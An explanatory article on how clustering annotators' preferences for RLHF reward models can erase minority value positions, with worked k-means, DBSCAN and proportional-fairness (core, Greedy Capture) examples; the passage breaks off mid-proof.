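# How clustering human preferences can erase minority value positions, and what fairness constraints can prevent

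## How many people's preferences are reduced to a few groups

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the most common method for steering the behaviour of a language model, the AI system behind a chatbot. People called annotators compare sample answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the developer trains the language model to give answers that the second model scores highly. The method works best when people largely agree on what makes a good answer, but they often disagree, sometimes over values, such as how much room a chatbot should give to religion or how blunt its advice should be. A separate system for every person is rarely practical, so many researchers propose sorting people or their opinions into a few groups, which is called clustering, and using one scoring model, statement or principle to represent each group. Clustering deliberately discards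 detail, and views that few people hold are the easiest to lose.

### From one judgement to a trained model

Suppose a user writes to a chatbot, "I'm struggling with a loss." An annotator compares two candidate replies, one that invokes the support of faith and one that says healing takes time. The example comes from Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), who collected preference data in five countries for *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*. This annotator is religious and picks the first reply. The choice becomes one row of preference data, which contains the prompt, the chosen response and the rejected response.

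Some interfaces record how strongly annotators prefer one response over another. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes an early one from the AI company Anthropic, where annotators marked their preference on an eight-point scale running from strong support for one response to strong support for the other. Before training the reward model, the developers reduced each mark to a binary choice, discarding the strength of the preference.

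To train InstructGPT, an early chatbot-style model from OpenAI, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors and asked them to rank between four and nine responses to each prompt, as described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. A ranking of four responses contains 6 pairwise comparisons and a ranking of nine contains 36, so one person can produce dozens of comparisons in a single sitting. This stage used about 33,000 prompts.

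From these rows the developer trains a reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, r. The link between the numbers and the recorded choices is nearly always the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. For responses A and B to the same prompt, the probability that an annotator prefers A is

P(A ≻ B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))] = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−t)).

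The predicted probability that one response is chosen over another depends only on the gap between their scores. Equal scores give even odds, a gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring response about a 73% chance, and a gap of 2 gives it about 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Each comparison adds a penalty of −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), which is small if the chosen response scores well above the rejected one and large if it scores below.

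In a pool of a hundred annotators, ninety might prefer the secular reply and ten the religious one. If nothing else constrains the scores, the penalty is lowest when the formula gives the secular reply a 90% chance of being preferred, which happens at a score gap of log 9, about 2.2. The ten who prefer the religious reply keep the gap from growing without limit, but they don't change which reply scores higher.

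In the last step, the developer trains the language model to produce high-scoring responses, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting behaviour. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), a survey that treats training on human feedback as a kind of voting, gives the ideal result of this step. The new probability of a response is proportional to its old probability times exp(βr), where r is the response's score and β sets how strongly training favours high scores. If the secular and religious replies start out equally likely and the secular one scores 2.2 higher, as above, the trained model gives the secular reply nine times as often when β = 1 and 729 times (9³) as often when β = 3. Real training only approximates this ideal, but it can turn a ninety-to-ten split among annotators into a model that almost never gives the reply the minority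 prefers.

### Why developers compress

Training a separate reward model for each person would avoid the problem in principle. In *Proportionality in Ranking Compression*, Halpern, Liu and colleagues (2026) call this "computationally prohibitive" for populations of millions or billions. Human data is also expensive. Lambert estimates that a smaller contract with a data vendor costs roughly $500,000 for about six weeks of delivery, and many teams now use other AI models to replace some of the human judgements.

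The second difficulty, which money would not fix, is that each person supplies few comparisons, because each one requires reading two responses and thinking about them. Xu, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested *PerSPL*, a method for fitting reward models to individual users, on real chatbot comparisons with 25 labelled pairs for each user in the training set and 12 for each new user. InstructGPT's reward model had six billion parameters, far more than 25 comparisons can determine. Methods for individual users therefore have to rely mostly on other people's data, typically by describing each person as a blend of a few shared reward components.

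Grouping is the cruder way to borrow data from other people. Two hundred people with 25 comparisons each give a group 5,000 comparisons to train on, while four people give it only 100. Small groups will therefore probably have trouble getting a model of their own.

Some researchers also want the number of groups to be small. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, argue that fitting a system too closely to each user can reinforce existing biases and create echo chambers, and that a small set of reward functions limits this risk while keeping some diversity. Their work belongs to pluralistic reward modelling, which tries to learn several reward functions, or a distribution over them, so that conflicting values stay separate.

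### What developers cluster

The most obvious approach is to cluster the annotators, either by demographic traits such as age or country, or by how similar their answers are.

A developer can also work from the comparisons alone, without sorting people into groups. This suits datasets that don't record who made which choice. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues look for a small set of reward functions in which the share that scores a response higher than its alternative matches the share of annotators who prefer it.

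Members of the public may also write or vote on statements about how an AI should act, and a developer may condense these into a short list of principles, often called a constitution, for use in training. To cluster the statements, a program first turns each one into an embedding, a list of numbers that gives its position in a space where similar statements are meant to be close together.

Rankings are the most abstract case. A reward function orders any set of candidate responses, so for many purposes a researcher can treat it as a ranking and ask which k rankings best represent the n rankings of a whole population. Answering this requires a measure of distance between rankings. A common one is the Kendall tau distance, which counts the pairs of items that two rankings put in opposite order.

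### How the groups are formed

The best-known clustering method is k-means, where k is the number of groups the developer asks for. Imagine five annotators who rate, from 0 to 10, how much religious language they want in a message of condolence, and who answer 0, 1, 2, 8 and 10. With k = 2, the program picks two starting centres, say 0 and 1. It assigns each person to the nearest centre, which puts the first person alone and the other four together. Then it moves each centre to the average of its members, giving 0 and 5.25. On the next pass, the people at 1 and 2 are closer to the centre at 0 and switch groups, so the new averages are 1 and 9. Another pass changes nothing, so the program stops. K-means aims to minimise the sum of squared distances from each person to the nearest centre, but poorly chosen starting centres can leave it with a larger sum than necessary. It also works best on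 compact, roundish groups, and scikit-learn's *2.3. Clustering*, the guide to a standard software library, warns that it responds poorly to elongated or irregular ones. Because each centre is an average, it can land on a position that no member holds, as the centre at 9 does in this example.

Density-based clustering does not require the developer to choose k. In DBSCAN, the standard version, the developer chooses a radius and a minimum headcount instead. A person with at least that many people within the radius, counting themselves, is a core point. The program joins core points within the radius of one another into a cluster, then adds anyone else within the radius of a core point. It labels the remaining people "noise". This method can find clusters of any shape, and it keeps outliers from shifting a cluster's centre. But if the minimum headcount is five, four people who agree perfectly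 with each other and with nobody else are labelled noise.

A mixture model assumes that the data came from k hidden sources, each producing judgements with its own probabilities. The usual fitting procedure, expectation-maximisation, alternates between estimating which source each person belongs to and re-estimating each source from the people assigned to it. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) applies this to annotators, with a reward model as each source. For each reward model, it multiplies the Bradley–Terry probabilities of an annotator's recorded choices, then assigns the annotator to the model with the highest product. Someone whose three choices have probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 under one model and 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 under another is assigned to the first, because its product is 0.504 and the other's is 0.048. The method then retrains each reward model on its own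 members' choices and repeats both steps. Mixture models can also give a person partial membership in several groups, but *MaxMin-RLHF* assigns each annotator wholly to one.

### What counts as a minority value position

A minority value position is a stable view, held by a small share of the population, on how an AI should behave. Its holders need not belong to a demographic minority. Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people, in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, and had them choose among responses that leaned either traditional or secular, and towards either security or self-expression. In all five countries, a substantial share of people fell into each of the four combinations, so grouping them by country would put people with all four outlooks in every group. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues make the same point about finer traits,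 noting that annotators who match on every trait a dataset records can still disagree sharply.

Labelling errors are hard to tell apart from minority positions because both appear in the data as choices that most people didn't make. The InstructGPT contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time. The remaining 27% includes misreadings, near-ties and real differences of outlook, but the percentage alone doesn't show how much each contributes. Many comparisons from the same person can help distinguish errors from settled views, since errors should scatter across topics and directions, while someone with a settled view will keep choosing the same way whenever the question comes up. Most datasets don't have enough comparisons per person to do this.

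Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues describe human preferences as fluid and highly dependent on context rather than stable, and they criticize clustering for assuming that each group has one coherent outlook across topics. If they are right, someone may hold a minority position about religion and a majority position about everything else, and a single group label will misdescribe that person on some topic.

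### Three routes to erasure

Erasure, the loss of a position from the compressed output, can happen by merging. If fifty people are at 0 on the condolence scale, forty at 4 and ten at 8, k-means with two centres can end with centres at 0 and 4.8, the second being the average of the forty and the ten. The ten still belong to a cluster, but its centre is close to the forty. Reward models can merge people in the same way. In an example from *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026), one user prefers a formal response and another a casual one, and a shared reward model gives the two responses nearly equal scores, which serves neither user.

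A position can also disappear because a method treats it as noise. DBSCAN does this explicitly by labeling some points as noise. Most RLHF methods do it less visibly. As *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (2026) points out, they assume a single underlying reward function and so treat disagreement as noise. Many developers go further, according to the survey by Halpern and colleagues, and replace each set of votes with the majority's answer before training starts, so the data no longer distinguishes a 90–10 split from a unanimous vote.

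Developers sometimes discard unusual preferences deliberately. In their work on calibrated rewards, Halpern and colleagues prove that a developer can remove extreme outliers from a set of reward functions with a limited loss of accuracy. They want this option because of a reasonable worry that an outlier might reward behaviour most annotators would strongly reject. However, their test for an outlier measures how often a reward function disagrees with a randomly chosen annotator, so a harmless but unusual outlook can score as badly as a dangerous one.

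Finally, a position can survive clustering and get its own reward model, but still be outvoted when the models are combined. In their paper on rankings, Halpern and colleagues mention a proposal in which the reward models vote on the final output as a jury. If nine of ten models vote for the same response, the tenth has no effect on the result, however accurately it represents its group. A system can avoid this by showing several answers side by side, letting the user choose a model, or drawing a model at random in proportion to its weight. With random drawing, a group with a tenth of the weight supplies about a tenth of the answers.

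Training a single reward model on everyone's comparisons puts all annotators in one group (k = 1) and merges their positions. The result behaves much like a Borda count, a voting rule that rewards broad acceptability. Chakraborty and colleagues tested the effect on two groups of annotators with different preferences, both simulated with GPT-4. When the groups were equal in size, the single reward model predicted the second group's choices correctly 70% of the time. Accuracy for the second group fell to 49%, about chance, when the first group outnumbered it two to one, and to 42% at ten to one. Accuracy for the larger group rose from 67% to about 72%. Most of the second group's drop had already occurred at two to one, when it still made up a third of the annotators.

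A larger k (the number of clusters) allows more positions to be represented, but k-means does not guarantee a centre to a group of a given size. Proportional fairness is the general name for rules that provide such a guarantee.

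## Theory: when a small group gets its own centre

The cost formula of k-means, rather than the density of the majority, determines which groups end up with a centre, although a common account is that centres go where people are most concentrated. *Imbalanced Data Clustering using Equilibrium K-Means* (He, 2024) states that centres tend to crowd into large clusters, which reduces accuracy when the real groups differ in size. For a developer clustering annotators, this would mean several reward models for the majority and a shared one for everybody else. This does happen, but in some cases k-means does the opposite.

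### What it costs to merge two groups

With k fixed, if one group gets an extra centre, two others must share one. The useful quantity is therefore the increase in the sum of squared distances when two clusters merge.

Take n1 people and n2 people whose averages lie a distance L apart. Großwendt, Röglin and Schmidt (2019), in *Analysis of Ward's Method*, start from a standard fact: moving a cluster's centre away from its members' average raises the cost by the number of members times the square of the distance moved. The merged cluster's centre is the average of everyone, which lies between the two old averages and nearer the larger group. It is n2·L/(n1+n2) from the first average and n1·L/(n1+n2) from the second. The cost therefore rises by

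n1·[n2·L/(n1+n2)]² + n2·[n1·L/(n1+n2)]² = [n1·n2/(n1+n2)]·L².

*ELKI* (2019), the documentation of a data-analysis library, gives the same formula for Ward's method. The method starts with each person in a separate cluster and repeatedly merges the two clusters whose merger adds least to the total squared distance between people and their cluster centres.

The factor n1·n2/(n1+n2) is half the size of either group when the two are equal, and it approaches the size of the smaller group as the other grows. For a group of 100, it is 50 when merging with another 100, 90 with 900, and 99 with 9,000. Merging a minority into a much larger group therefore increases the total squared error by roughly the minority's headcount times its squared distance from that group, and the larger group's size hardly matters. In the earlier condolence example, fifty people are at 0, forty at 4 and ten at 8, so neighbouring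 groups are equally far apart. Merging the forty with the ten adds 128 to the error, while merging the fifty with the forty adds 356, so the ten lose their centre.

### A majority of 900 and a minority of 100

Suppose 1,000 people answer one question and a developer asks for two clusters. The answers of 900 people follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with standard deviation σ. The other 100 all give the same answer, at a distance D from the majority's average. If each group has its own centre, the squared distances between answers and their centre add up to zero for the minority and 900σ² for the majority.

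The alternative is to cut the majority down the middle and put the minority in with the nearer half. Each half of a normal distribution has its average about 0.80σ from the middle (exactly, σ√(2/π)), so the cut saves 900 × 0.637σ², or about 573σ². The minority now shares a cluster with 450 people whose average is D − 0.80σ away, which costs 450 × 100/550 = 81.8 times (D − 0.80σ)². The two arrangements cost the same when

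(D − 0.80σ)² = 573σ²/81.8 ≈ 7.0σ², which gives D ≈ 3.4σ.

When the minority is less than 3.4σ from the majority's mean, splitting the majority and absorbing the minority gives a lower clustering error. That distance is so large that we would expect fewer than one of the 900 people in the majority to hold a view that extreme on that side.

A smaller group must be much farther from the majority to get its own centre. With 950 people in the majority and 50 in the minority, the threshold is about 4.5σ. With 990 and 10, splitting the majority lowers the total squared distance by 630σ², while absorbing the ten raises it by only 9.8 × (D − 0.80σ)², so the threshold is about 8.8σ. When the minority is small, the threshold grows roughly with the square root of the majority-to-minority size ratio.

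These figures are approximate, because k-means can improve both arrangements by moving the dividing line. With 990 and 10 people, the fully optimised solution switches abruptly to giving the ten their own centre near 8.9σ. Just below that distance, the ten share a centre with about 390 members of the majority, and that centre is more than 7σ away from them.

With 900 people in the majority and 100 in the minority, the minority gets its own centre gradually as the groups move apart. When they are 3σ apart, the minority's cluster also contains about 200 members of the majority. That falls to about 100 at 3.6σ and about seven at 5σ. At 3.6σ, the minority makes up half of its cluster, but the centre is still almost a full σ short of the minority's view. Checking only whether the minority has a cluster would miss this.

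On a bounded answer scale, some minorities cannot get their own centre. Suppose the majority averages 3 on a scale from 0 to 10, with a standard deviation of 1.5. A minority making up 10% of the population gets its own centre if its members answer about 8.2, but a minority of 1% would have to answer about 16, which is above the scale's maximum.

A minority can also fail to get its own centre because the majority is divided over a different question. Suppose there is a second question on which the majority's answers spread three times as widely, and on which the minority agrees with the majority's average. Splitting the majority along this question reduces the total squared distance by nine times as much as splitting it along the first. The 100 people in the minority now have to be about 7.6σ away on the first question to get their own centre. A religious minority could therefore lose its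 reward model because everyone else disagrees about how blunt a chatbot should be.

### When dense groups have to share

A group can be tightly packed and still not get its own centre. *Proportionally Fair Clustering* (Chen, Fain and colleagues, 2019) gives an example with k = 3 and three groups of equal size. Group A is spread over a large sphere. Groups B and C are small, tight spheres close to each other and very far from A. The solution that minimises the clustering objective gives A two centres and makes B and C share the third.

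The merge formula shows when this happens. Suppose each group has 300 people and, to keep the arithmetic simple, A's members are spread normally along a line with standard deviation σ. Splitting A reduces the total squared distance by 300 × 0.637σ², or 191σ². If B and C are tight and a distance L apart, merging them increases it by (300 × 300/600)L², or 150L². B and C therefore share a centre whenever L is less than about 1.13σ, however closely the members of each group agree. Chen and colleagues compare the groups to neighbourhoods, with a suburb getting two of three public parks while two dense urban centres share the third. B and C each hold a third of the population, so each is entitled to a centre under the core, a fairness guarantee based on group size.

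Whether a small group gets its own centre depends on its size times its squared distance from the others. Doubling that distance helps the group as much as quadrupling its headcount. A large majority attracts extra centres if its members are spread out, because splitting it then greatly reduces the total squared distance between people and their centres. If all 900 people in the earlier example agreed exactly, splitting them would not reduce that total, and the 100 would get a centre however close they were to the 900.

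The same calculation can also favour outliers. In another example from Chen and colleagues, six people share three centres. Two people are at one point, two are at another point a distance of 1 away, and the last two are extremely far from everyone, including each other. Merging the two pairs adds only 1 to the clustering objective, so each outlier gets a centre and the other four people share one.

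Blanchard, Jaffe and Zhivotovskiy (2026), in *Consistency and inconsistency in k-means clustering*, show that this can keep happening as the data grow. They draw numbers from a distribution with very heavy tails, for which the correct pair of centres is −2 and 2. Repeatedly, one extreme value gets its own centre and all the other values share a centre near 0. Answers on a scale from 0 to 10 cannot be that extreme, but measurements with no upper limit, such as the fitted parameters of a personal reward model, might be.

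### The tendency towards equal sizes

In real data, small groups often lose out. Xiong, Wu and Chen (2006), in *K-means clustering versus validation measures*, found that k-means tends to produce clusters of fairly similar sizes, which is now called the uniform effect. They measured it with the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the cluster sizes divided by their average. It equals zero when all clusters are the same size. In their experiments, k-means produced clusters with values between roughly 0.3 and 1.0.

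In *Adapting the Right Measures for K-means Clustering*, Wu, Xiong and Chen (2009) report the effect on a sports data set. The true classes had a coefficient of 1.02, but the seven clusters k-means produced had one of 0.42. They also construct a case with 50 documents in classes of 30, 10, 6, 2 and 2. An evenly sized clustering splits the largest class into three clusters of ten, keeps the class of ten whole, and combines the other three classes into one cluster, where the two smallest have, in their word, "disappeared".

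A developer might not notice that the small classes have been lost. Purity, a common quality score, is the share of items that belong to the largest class in their cluster. The clustering that loses the two small classes scores 0.92, while a better one, which gives every class its own cluster but misplaces five documents, scores 0.90. Two other widely used measures, entropy and mutual information, also give the worse clustering a better score. Wu and colleagues recommend the van Dongen criterion, which also takes into account whether each class has stayed together. A developer who has even a few labelled minority members could use it in the same way.

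He traces the uniform effect to the k-means formula. With two clusters, minimising the k-means objective is the same as maximising n1·n2·L², where L is the distance between the two averages. If L stays fixed, the product is largest when the clusters are equal in size. In real data, L changes with the split, so a small group far enough away can produce a larger value than an even split. *Are Easy Data Easy (for K-Means)* (2023) reports results consistent with this from tests of k-means variants on artificial clusters of between 12 and 96 points. Errors followed no obvious pattern by cluster size and depended most on how well separated the clusters were. However, the largest clusters were only eight times the size of the smallest, a milder imbalance than when one person in a hundred holds a value position.

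Other methods have other biases. *A Data Distribution View of Clustering Algorithms* compares k-means with UPGMA, which merges clusters according to the average distance between their members. UPGMA produced very unequal clusters, with coefficients between 1.0 and 2.5. In *Clustering*, Ben-David (2018) says k-means may split a dense cloud of points and put distant points in the same cluster, to avoid the penalty for having too many points in one cluster. He complains that people mostly choose a method because it is fast, familiar or already installed. With preference data, the choice of method partly determines whether a small group gets its own cluster.

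### When there are many centres

A theorem from signal processing describes where the centres go when k is large. Engineers call the problem quantization, in which they store k values and replace each incoming signal with the nearest one. According to *Local crystallization in three-dimensional quantization* (2026), work on the one-dimensional case began in the late 1940s, Zador extended it to more dimensions, and Graf and Luschgy gave the first complete proof of the general theorem.

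Koyuncu (2020) states the version for k-means in *Quantizing Multiple Sources to a Common Cluster Center*. The density of centres at a point, λ, is proportional to f^(d/(d+2)), where f is the population density at that point and d is the number of dimensions.

The exponent comes from a short argument, which *Asymptotics for Optimal Empirical Quantization of Measures* (2024) sketches in a more general form. Where centres have density λ, each covers a volume of about 1/(kλ), so the typical distance to a centre is about (kλ)^(−1/d) and its square is about (kλ)^(−2/d). Multiplying this square by f gives the squared error at that point. In the best arrangement, moving a centre cannot reduce the total error, which requires f·λ^(−2/d − 1) to be the same everywhere. Solving for λ gives the law.

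Since the exponent is less than 1, sparse regions get more centres per person than dense ones. The table compares two regions, one with 100 times the population density of the other.

| Dimensions (d) | Exponent | Centres per unit of space: dense region ÷ sparse region | Centres per person: sparse region ÷ dense region |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 4.6 | 21.5 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 10 | 10 |
| 10 | 0.83 | 46 | 2.2 |
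| 100 | 0.98 | 91 | 1.1 |

In one dimension, k-means gives people with unusual views far more centres than their share of the population, because a few people far from any centre add a lot of squared distance. In 100 dimensions, each region gets centres almost in proportion to its population. Sparse regions also gain less under k-median, which adds up plain distances instead of squares. By the general formula in *Optimal Riemannian quantization with an application to air traffic analysis* (2018), the exponent for k-median is d/(d+1), so in one dimension the 21.5 in the table would fall to 10.

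*Asymptotics for Optimal Empirical Quantization of Measures* explains that if every centre has to represent the same number of people, the density of centres is exactly proportional to the population density. Sparse regions then lose the more than proportional share of centres that ordinary k-means gives them.

The law gives little assurance that a small group will get its own centre when a developer has only a few reward models. If centres are allocated in proportion to population, a group with 1% of the population gets a tenth of a centre when k = 10, which may well mean none. The law also applies only once the centres are packed closely enough for the density to be nearly constant around each one. The average squared distance shrinks in proportion to k^(−2/d), so halving it takes 32 times as many centres in ten dimensions and about 10^15 times as many in a hundred. Text embeddings often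 have hundreds of dimensions. If people's judgements vary along only a few directions, d is that smaller number and the law becomes more useful. With two to ten centres, though, the merge arithmetic is the better guide.

### Groups lost to the procedure

Even when the optimal clustering gives a minority its own centre, the program may not find it. If it picks ten starting centres at random from the population, the chance that none of them belongs to a 5% group is 0.95^10, or about 60%. For a 1% group, it is about 90%. Tan, Steinbach and Kumar (2004), in *Introduction to Data Mining*, calculate that even with ten groups of equal size, the probability that ten random starting centres include one from each group is only 0.00036.

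The centres move on each pass, so the program can recover from a bad start, but it can also get stuck. In *Structures of Spurious Local Minima in k-means*, Qian, Zhang and Chen (2020) study three equal, well-separated groups centred at −2, 0 and 2 on a line. If two centres start in the group at −2 and the third starts at 1, midway between the other two groups, no small movement of the centres reduces the total squared distance from points to their nearest centres, and the program stops there. They prove that, when groups are well separated, essentially every such false solution has surplus centres inside one group and a single centre shared by several others. People in the groups that share a centre get a reward model trained on a blend of views that perhaps none of them holds.

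Fixing this problem takes little computation. Großwendt and colleagues describe k-means++ as the de facto standard way to start. It chooses a person as each new starting centre, with probability proportional to that person's squared distance from the nearest centre already chosen. In the 900/100 example, if the minority is at 6σ and the first starting centre falls on the majority's average, the second falls in the minority about 80% of the time, compared with 10% under uniform random choice. Developers can also run the program many times and keep the result with the smallest total squared distance. Neither step helps a minority at 3σ, because even the best possible result by that measure merges the minority with part of the majority.

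Raising k helps the small group, because each further split of the majority reduces the error less than the one before. If the ten people among 1,000 are now at a distance of 5σ, k-means achieves a lower error by placing every centre in the majority when there are two or three centres, but by giving the ten their own when there are four.

Brodinova, Zaharieva and colleagues (2017), in *Clustering of imbalanced high-dimensional media data*, show the same effect on a two-dimensional data set with one large group and two small ones. With k = 3, the true number of groups, k-means put part of the large group in with the small ones. With k = 6, it isolated both small groups and split the large one into four. Their method starts with these extra clusters, then merges neighbouring ones of similar density. In reward modelling, however, using more clusters leaves fewer comparisons to train on in each.

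The usual ways of choosing k aren't designed to detect small groups. The elbow method, for example, adds clusters until the total squared distance from people to their centres stops falling sharply. Suppose the population has a standard deviation of σ in each of ten dimensions, and ten people in 1,000 are 5σ away from the rest. Giving those ten their own centre lowers the total by about 2.4%, which is easy to overlook on a graph.

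To save time, a developer may cluster a random sample instead of the whole population, which can remove small groups before clustering begins. Carmel and Krauthgamer (2026), in *Coresets for k-Means*, prove that a modest sample can be enough, but for k of two or more their guarantees require every real cluster to hold some minimum share of the population. They acknowledge that a sample will probably miss a small cluster completely, and say that practitioners routinely treat very small fractions of the data as outliers. A sample of 200 people contains two members of a 1% group on average, and about 13% of the time it contains none.

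DBSCAN's noise label depends on a minimum headcount, but methods without one can also mislabel a small group as noise. Brodinova and colleagues use the Local Outlier Factor, a score that compares how tightly packed the data are around a point and around its nearest neighbours. A score near 1 means the point is well inside a cluster, and a much higher score marks an outlier. If the score uses each person's ten nearest neighbours and a group has only five members, at least six of the ten are outsiders, so all five members look isolated. Brodinova and colleagues want to flag such points because the rare items in a large video collection may be the interesting ones, whereas a developer cleaning preference data would more likely delete them.

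There are respectable statistical reasons for deleting small clusters. Blanchard and colleagues argue that if some clusters are moderately undersized, an analyst can discard them and trust the others. They also recommend versions of k-means that set a minimum cluster size, and discuss trimmed k-means, which leaves out a chosen fraction of the points. These methods all protect the remaining centres from outliers, but they don't distinguish outliers from a small group of people who agree with one another. A minimum cluster size of 5% prevents any smaller group from having its own cluster.

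Projection can erase a minority group before clustering begins. Developers often reduce data to a few dimensions first, usually with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions along which people vary most. The online consultation platform Polis does this with participants' votes. A minority with share p of the population, at distance D from everyone else, adds p(1 − p)D² to the variance along the direction on which it differs. Multiplied by the number of people, this equals the increase in the k-means objective when the minority is merged with everyone else. The groups whose merging raises the objective least are therefore also the ones that projection is most likely to hide.

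Suppose the program keeps two directions, and that opinions on two unrelated issues have variances of 4σ² and 3σ². On a third issue, the average opinion of a 5% minority differs from that of the majority by D, and the variance within each group is σ². The total variance on that issue is σ² + 0.0475D², which exceeds 3σ² only if D is more than about 6.5σ. If D is smaller, the program drops the third issue, the two groups overlap, and no value of k can separate them. A fairness guarantee applied after this step would not help, because it would measure distances along the same two directions.

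## Theory: the core, a guarantee for every large enough group

Whether k-means gives a group its own centre depends on both the group's size and its distance from everyone else, so a developer cannot promise any group a centre in advance. Chen and colleagues proposed a guarantee based on headcount instead. With n people and k centres, any n/k people have a justified complaint if some other centre would be closer to each of them than their current one. A clustering is proportionally fair if no group has such a complaint. Later papers call this property the core, a term from game theory for outcomes that no group could improve on by breaking away.

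### Quotas and blocking coalitions

The definition needs a set of n people, a set of candidate centres, and a distance d that obeys the triangle inequality, meaning that a detour through a third point is never shorter than the direct route. The developer chooses a set X of at most k centres, and d(i, X) is person i's distance to the nearest one. A blocking coalition is a group S of at least n/k people for whom there is a candidate centre y such that

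α · d(i, y) < d(i, X) for every person i in S.

A clustering is in the α-core if it has no blocking coalition. A group can block only if every member's distance would fall. When α = 1, any reduction counts. When α = 2, each member's distance must fall by more than half.

With annotators, the candidates could be reward models, and the distance between a person and a model could be the share of a fixed set of comparisons on which the model mispredicts the person's choice. If five reward models are selected for 1,000 annotators, a blocking coalition is a group of at least 200 people for whom one other available model would predict each member's choices better than any of the five.

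The threshold of n/k is the Hare quota. Elections more often use the Droop quota, the smallest whole number above n/(k+1), or 167 people in this example. Kellerhals and Peters (2025), in *Proportional Clustering, the β-Plurality Problem, and Metric Distortion*, point out that this is the smallest group size for which k full groups leave too few people to form another. A lower quota could not always be guaranteed. If it were 166, six far-apart groups of that size could each claim one of the five centres.

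With a single reward model (k = 1), the Hare quota is the whole population, so blocking requires everyone to agree. Under the Droop quota, a bare majority is enough, so neither rule guarantees a minority anything when there is only one model.

Most fairness rules in machine learning begin with a list of groups to protect, such as age or ethnic groups. The core needs no list because it applies to every possible subset of people. *Proportionally Fair Clustering Revisited* (Micha and Shah, 2020) gives two reasons to want this: a developer may not know which groups need protection, and an algorithm can satisfy a rule about listed attributes while still treating people unfairly. Both reasons are strong for value positions, which cut across countries and demographic traits and which few datasets record. If a group of annotators is large enough, sharing an outlook that nobody has named gives it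 the same claim as a group of the same size that shares a nationality.

### Greedy Capture on four positions

Chen and colleagues also gave an algorithm, Greedy Capture. It places a ball of radius zero around every candidate centre and grows all the balls at the same speed. Once a ball holds a full quota of people who don't yet have a centre, the algorithm opens a centre there and assigns those people to it. Balls around open centres keep growing and absorb any unassigned people they reach. The algorithm cannot open more than k centres, since each opening uses up a full quota of people.

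Suppose that of 1,000 people, 700 hold position A, 200 hold B, 60 hold C and 40 hold D. Everyone with the same position sits at the same point, the four points are far apart, and each is a candidate centre. The developer can train five reward models, so the Hare quota is 200.

At radius zero, the ball at A holds 700 people and the ball at B holds 200, so the algorithm opens both. The balls at C and D hold 60 and 40. As they grow, they can include each other's members, but that makes only 100 people, which is too few to open a centre, and everyone else already has one. Eventually the ball around A or B grows to include C and D. Greedy Capture stops with two centres open and three unused, and a tenth of the population has no reward model near its views.

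This result is in the core. The people at C and D would all gain from a centre of their own, but they fall 100 short of a coalition. The Droop quota of 167 doesn't help them either. To get a guarantee they need a larger k:

| Centres allowed (k) | Hare quota | Where Greedy Capture opens centres | Unused centres |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 200 | A, B | 3 |
| 10 | 100 | A, B, and one for C and D together | 7 |
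| 17 | 59 | A, B, C | 14 |
| 25 | 40 | A, B, C, D | 21 |

The row for k = 10 assumes that C and D are closer to each other than to A or B. Their shared centre is placed at one of the two positions, so the other is still lost. C is guaranteed its own centre only when k is at least 17, because at k = 16 the quota is 63. D is guaranteed one only when k is at least 25. (Under the Droop quota, C qualifies at 16 and D still needs 25.) In general, a group that makes up a share p of the population is guaranteed a centre only if k is at least 1/p, so a position held by 1% of people is guaranteed a reward model only if the developer trains at least 100.

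Four centres would have been enough to give every position its own, and k-means would have placed them that way because doing so reduces the total squared distance to zero. So k-means keeps both minorities here despite having no fairness guarantee, while Greedy Capture erases both. The core sets a minimum for large groups and leaves the remaining centres to the developer. Adding a centre never increases anyone's distance to their nearest centre, so it cannot create a blocking coalition. A developer who runs Greedy Capture should therefore place any centres the algorithm leaves unused. In this population, placing each one where it most reduces the total squared distance would serve both C and D.

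There may be fewer spare centres in practice. If the 700 people at A were spread out, a ball could open as soon as it held 200 of them, and A could take up to three centres. However, the core does not require large cohesive clusters to be represented in proportion to their size, as Kalayci, Kempe and Kher (2024) observe in *Proportional Representation in Metric Spaces and Low-Distortion Committee Selection*. If all 700 people agree completely, one centre satisfies them.

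### Why an exact solution can fail to exist

The exact core (α = 1) is sometimes empty, meaning every clustering has a blocking coalition. Chen and colleagues show this using an example with six people, six candidate centres and k = 3. The people form two groups of three, extremely far apart, and each group has three candidates nearby. The distances within a group are as follows.

| | Centre x | Centre y | Centre z |
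|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Person 2 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Person 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 |

Three centres must serve two groups, so at least one group gets at most one centre. Suppose it gets x. Persons 1 and 2 both prefer y, which cuts their distances from 2 to 1 and from 4 to 2. Two people meet the quota, so they block x. If the developer switches to y, persons 2 and 3 prefer z by the same margins, and if the developer switches to z, persons 3 and 1 prefer x. This is the voting paradox in which majorities prefer y to x, z to y and x to z. Both members of the blocking coalition halve their distances each time, so no clustering of these six people is in the α-core for any α below 2.

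So some approximation is unavoidable, and Greedy Capture achieves α = 1 + √2, or about 2.41, for every distance that obeys the triangle inequality. To prove this, suppose a group S meets the quota and wants to move to a candidate y that the algorithm did not open. Let j be the member of S farthest from y, at distance r. When the ball around y reached radius r, it covered all of S, so a centre would have opened there unless another centre x had already captured some member i of S. Let s be the distance from i to y. The ball around x had grown no larger than r when it captured i, so i is within r of x, and moving to y would improve i's distance by a factor of at most r/s. The route from j to x through y and i is at most 2r + s long, so moving to y would improve j's distance by a factor of at most (2r + s)/r = 2 + s/r.

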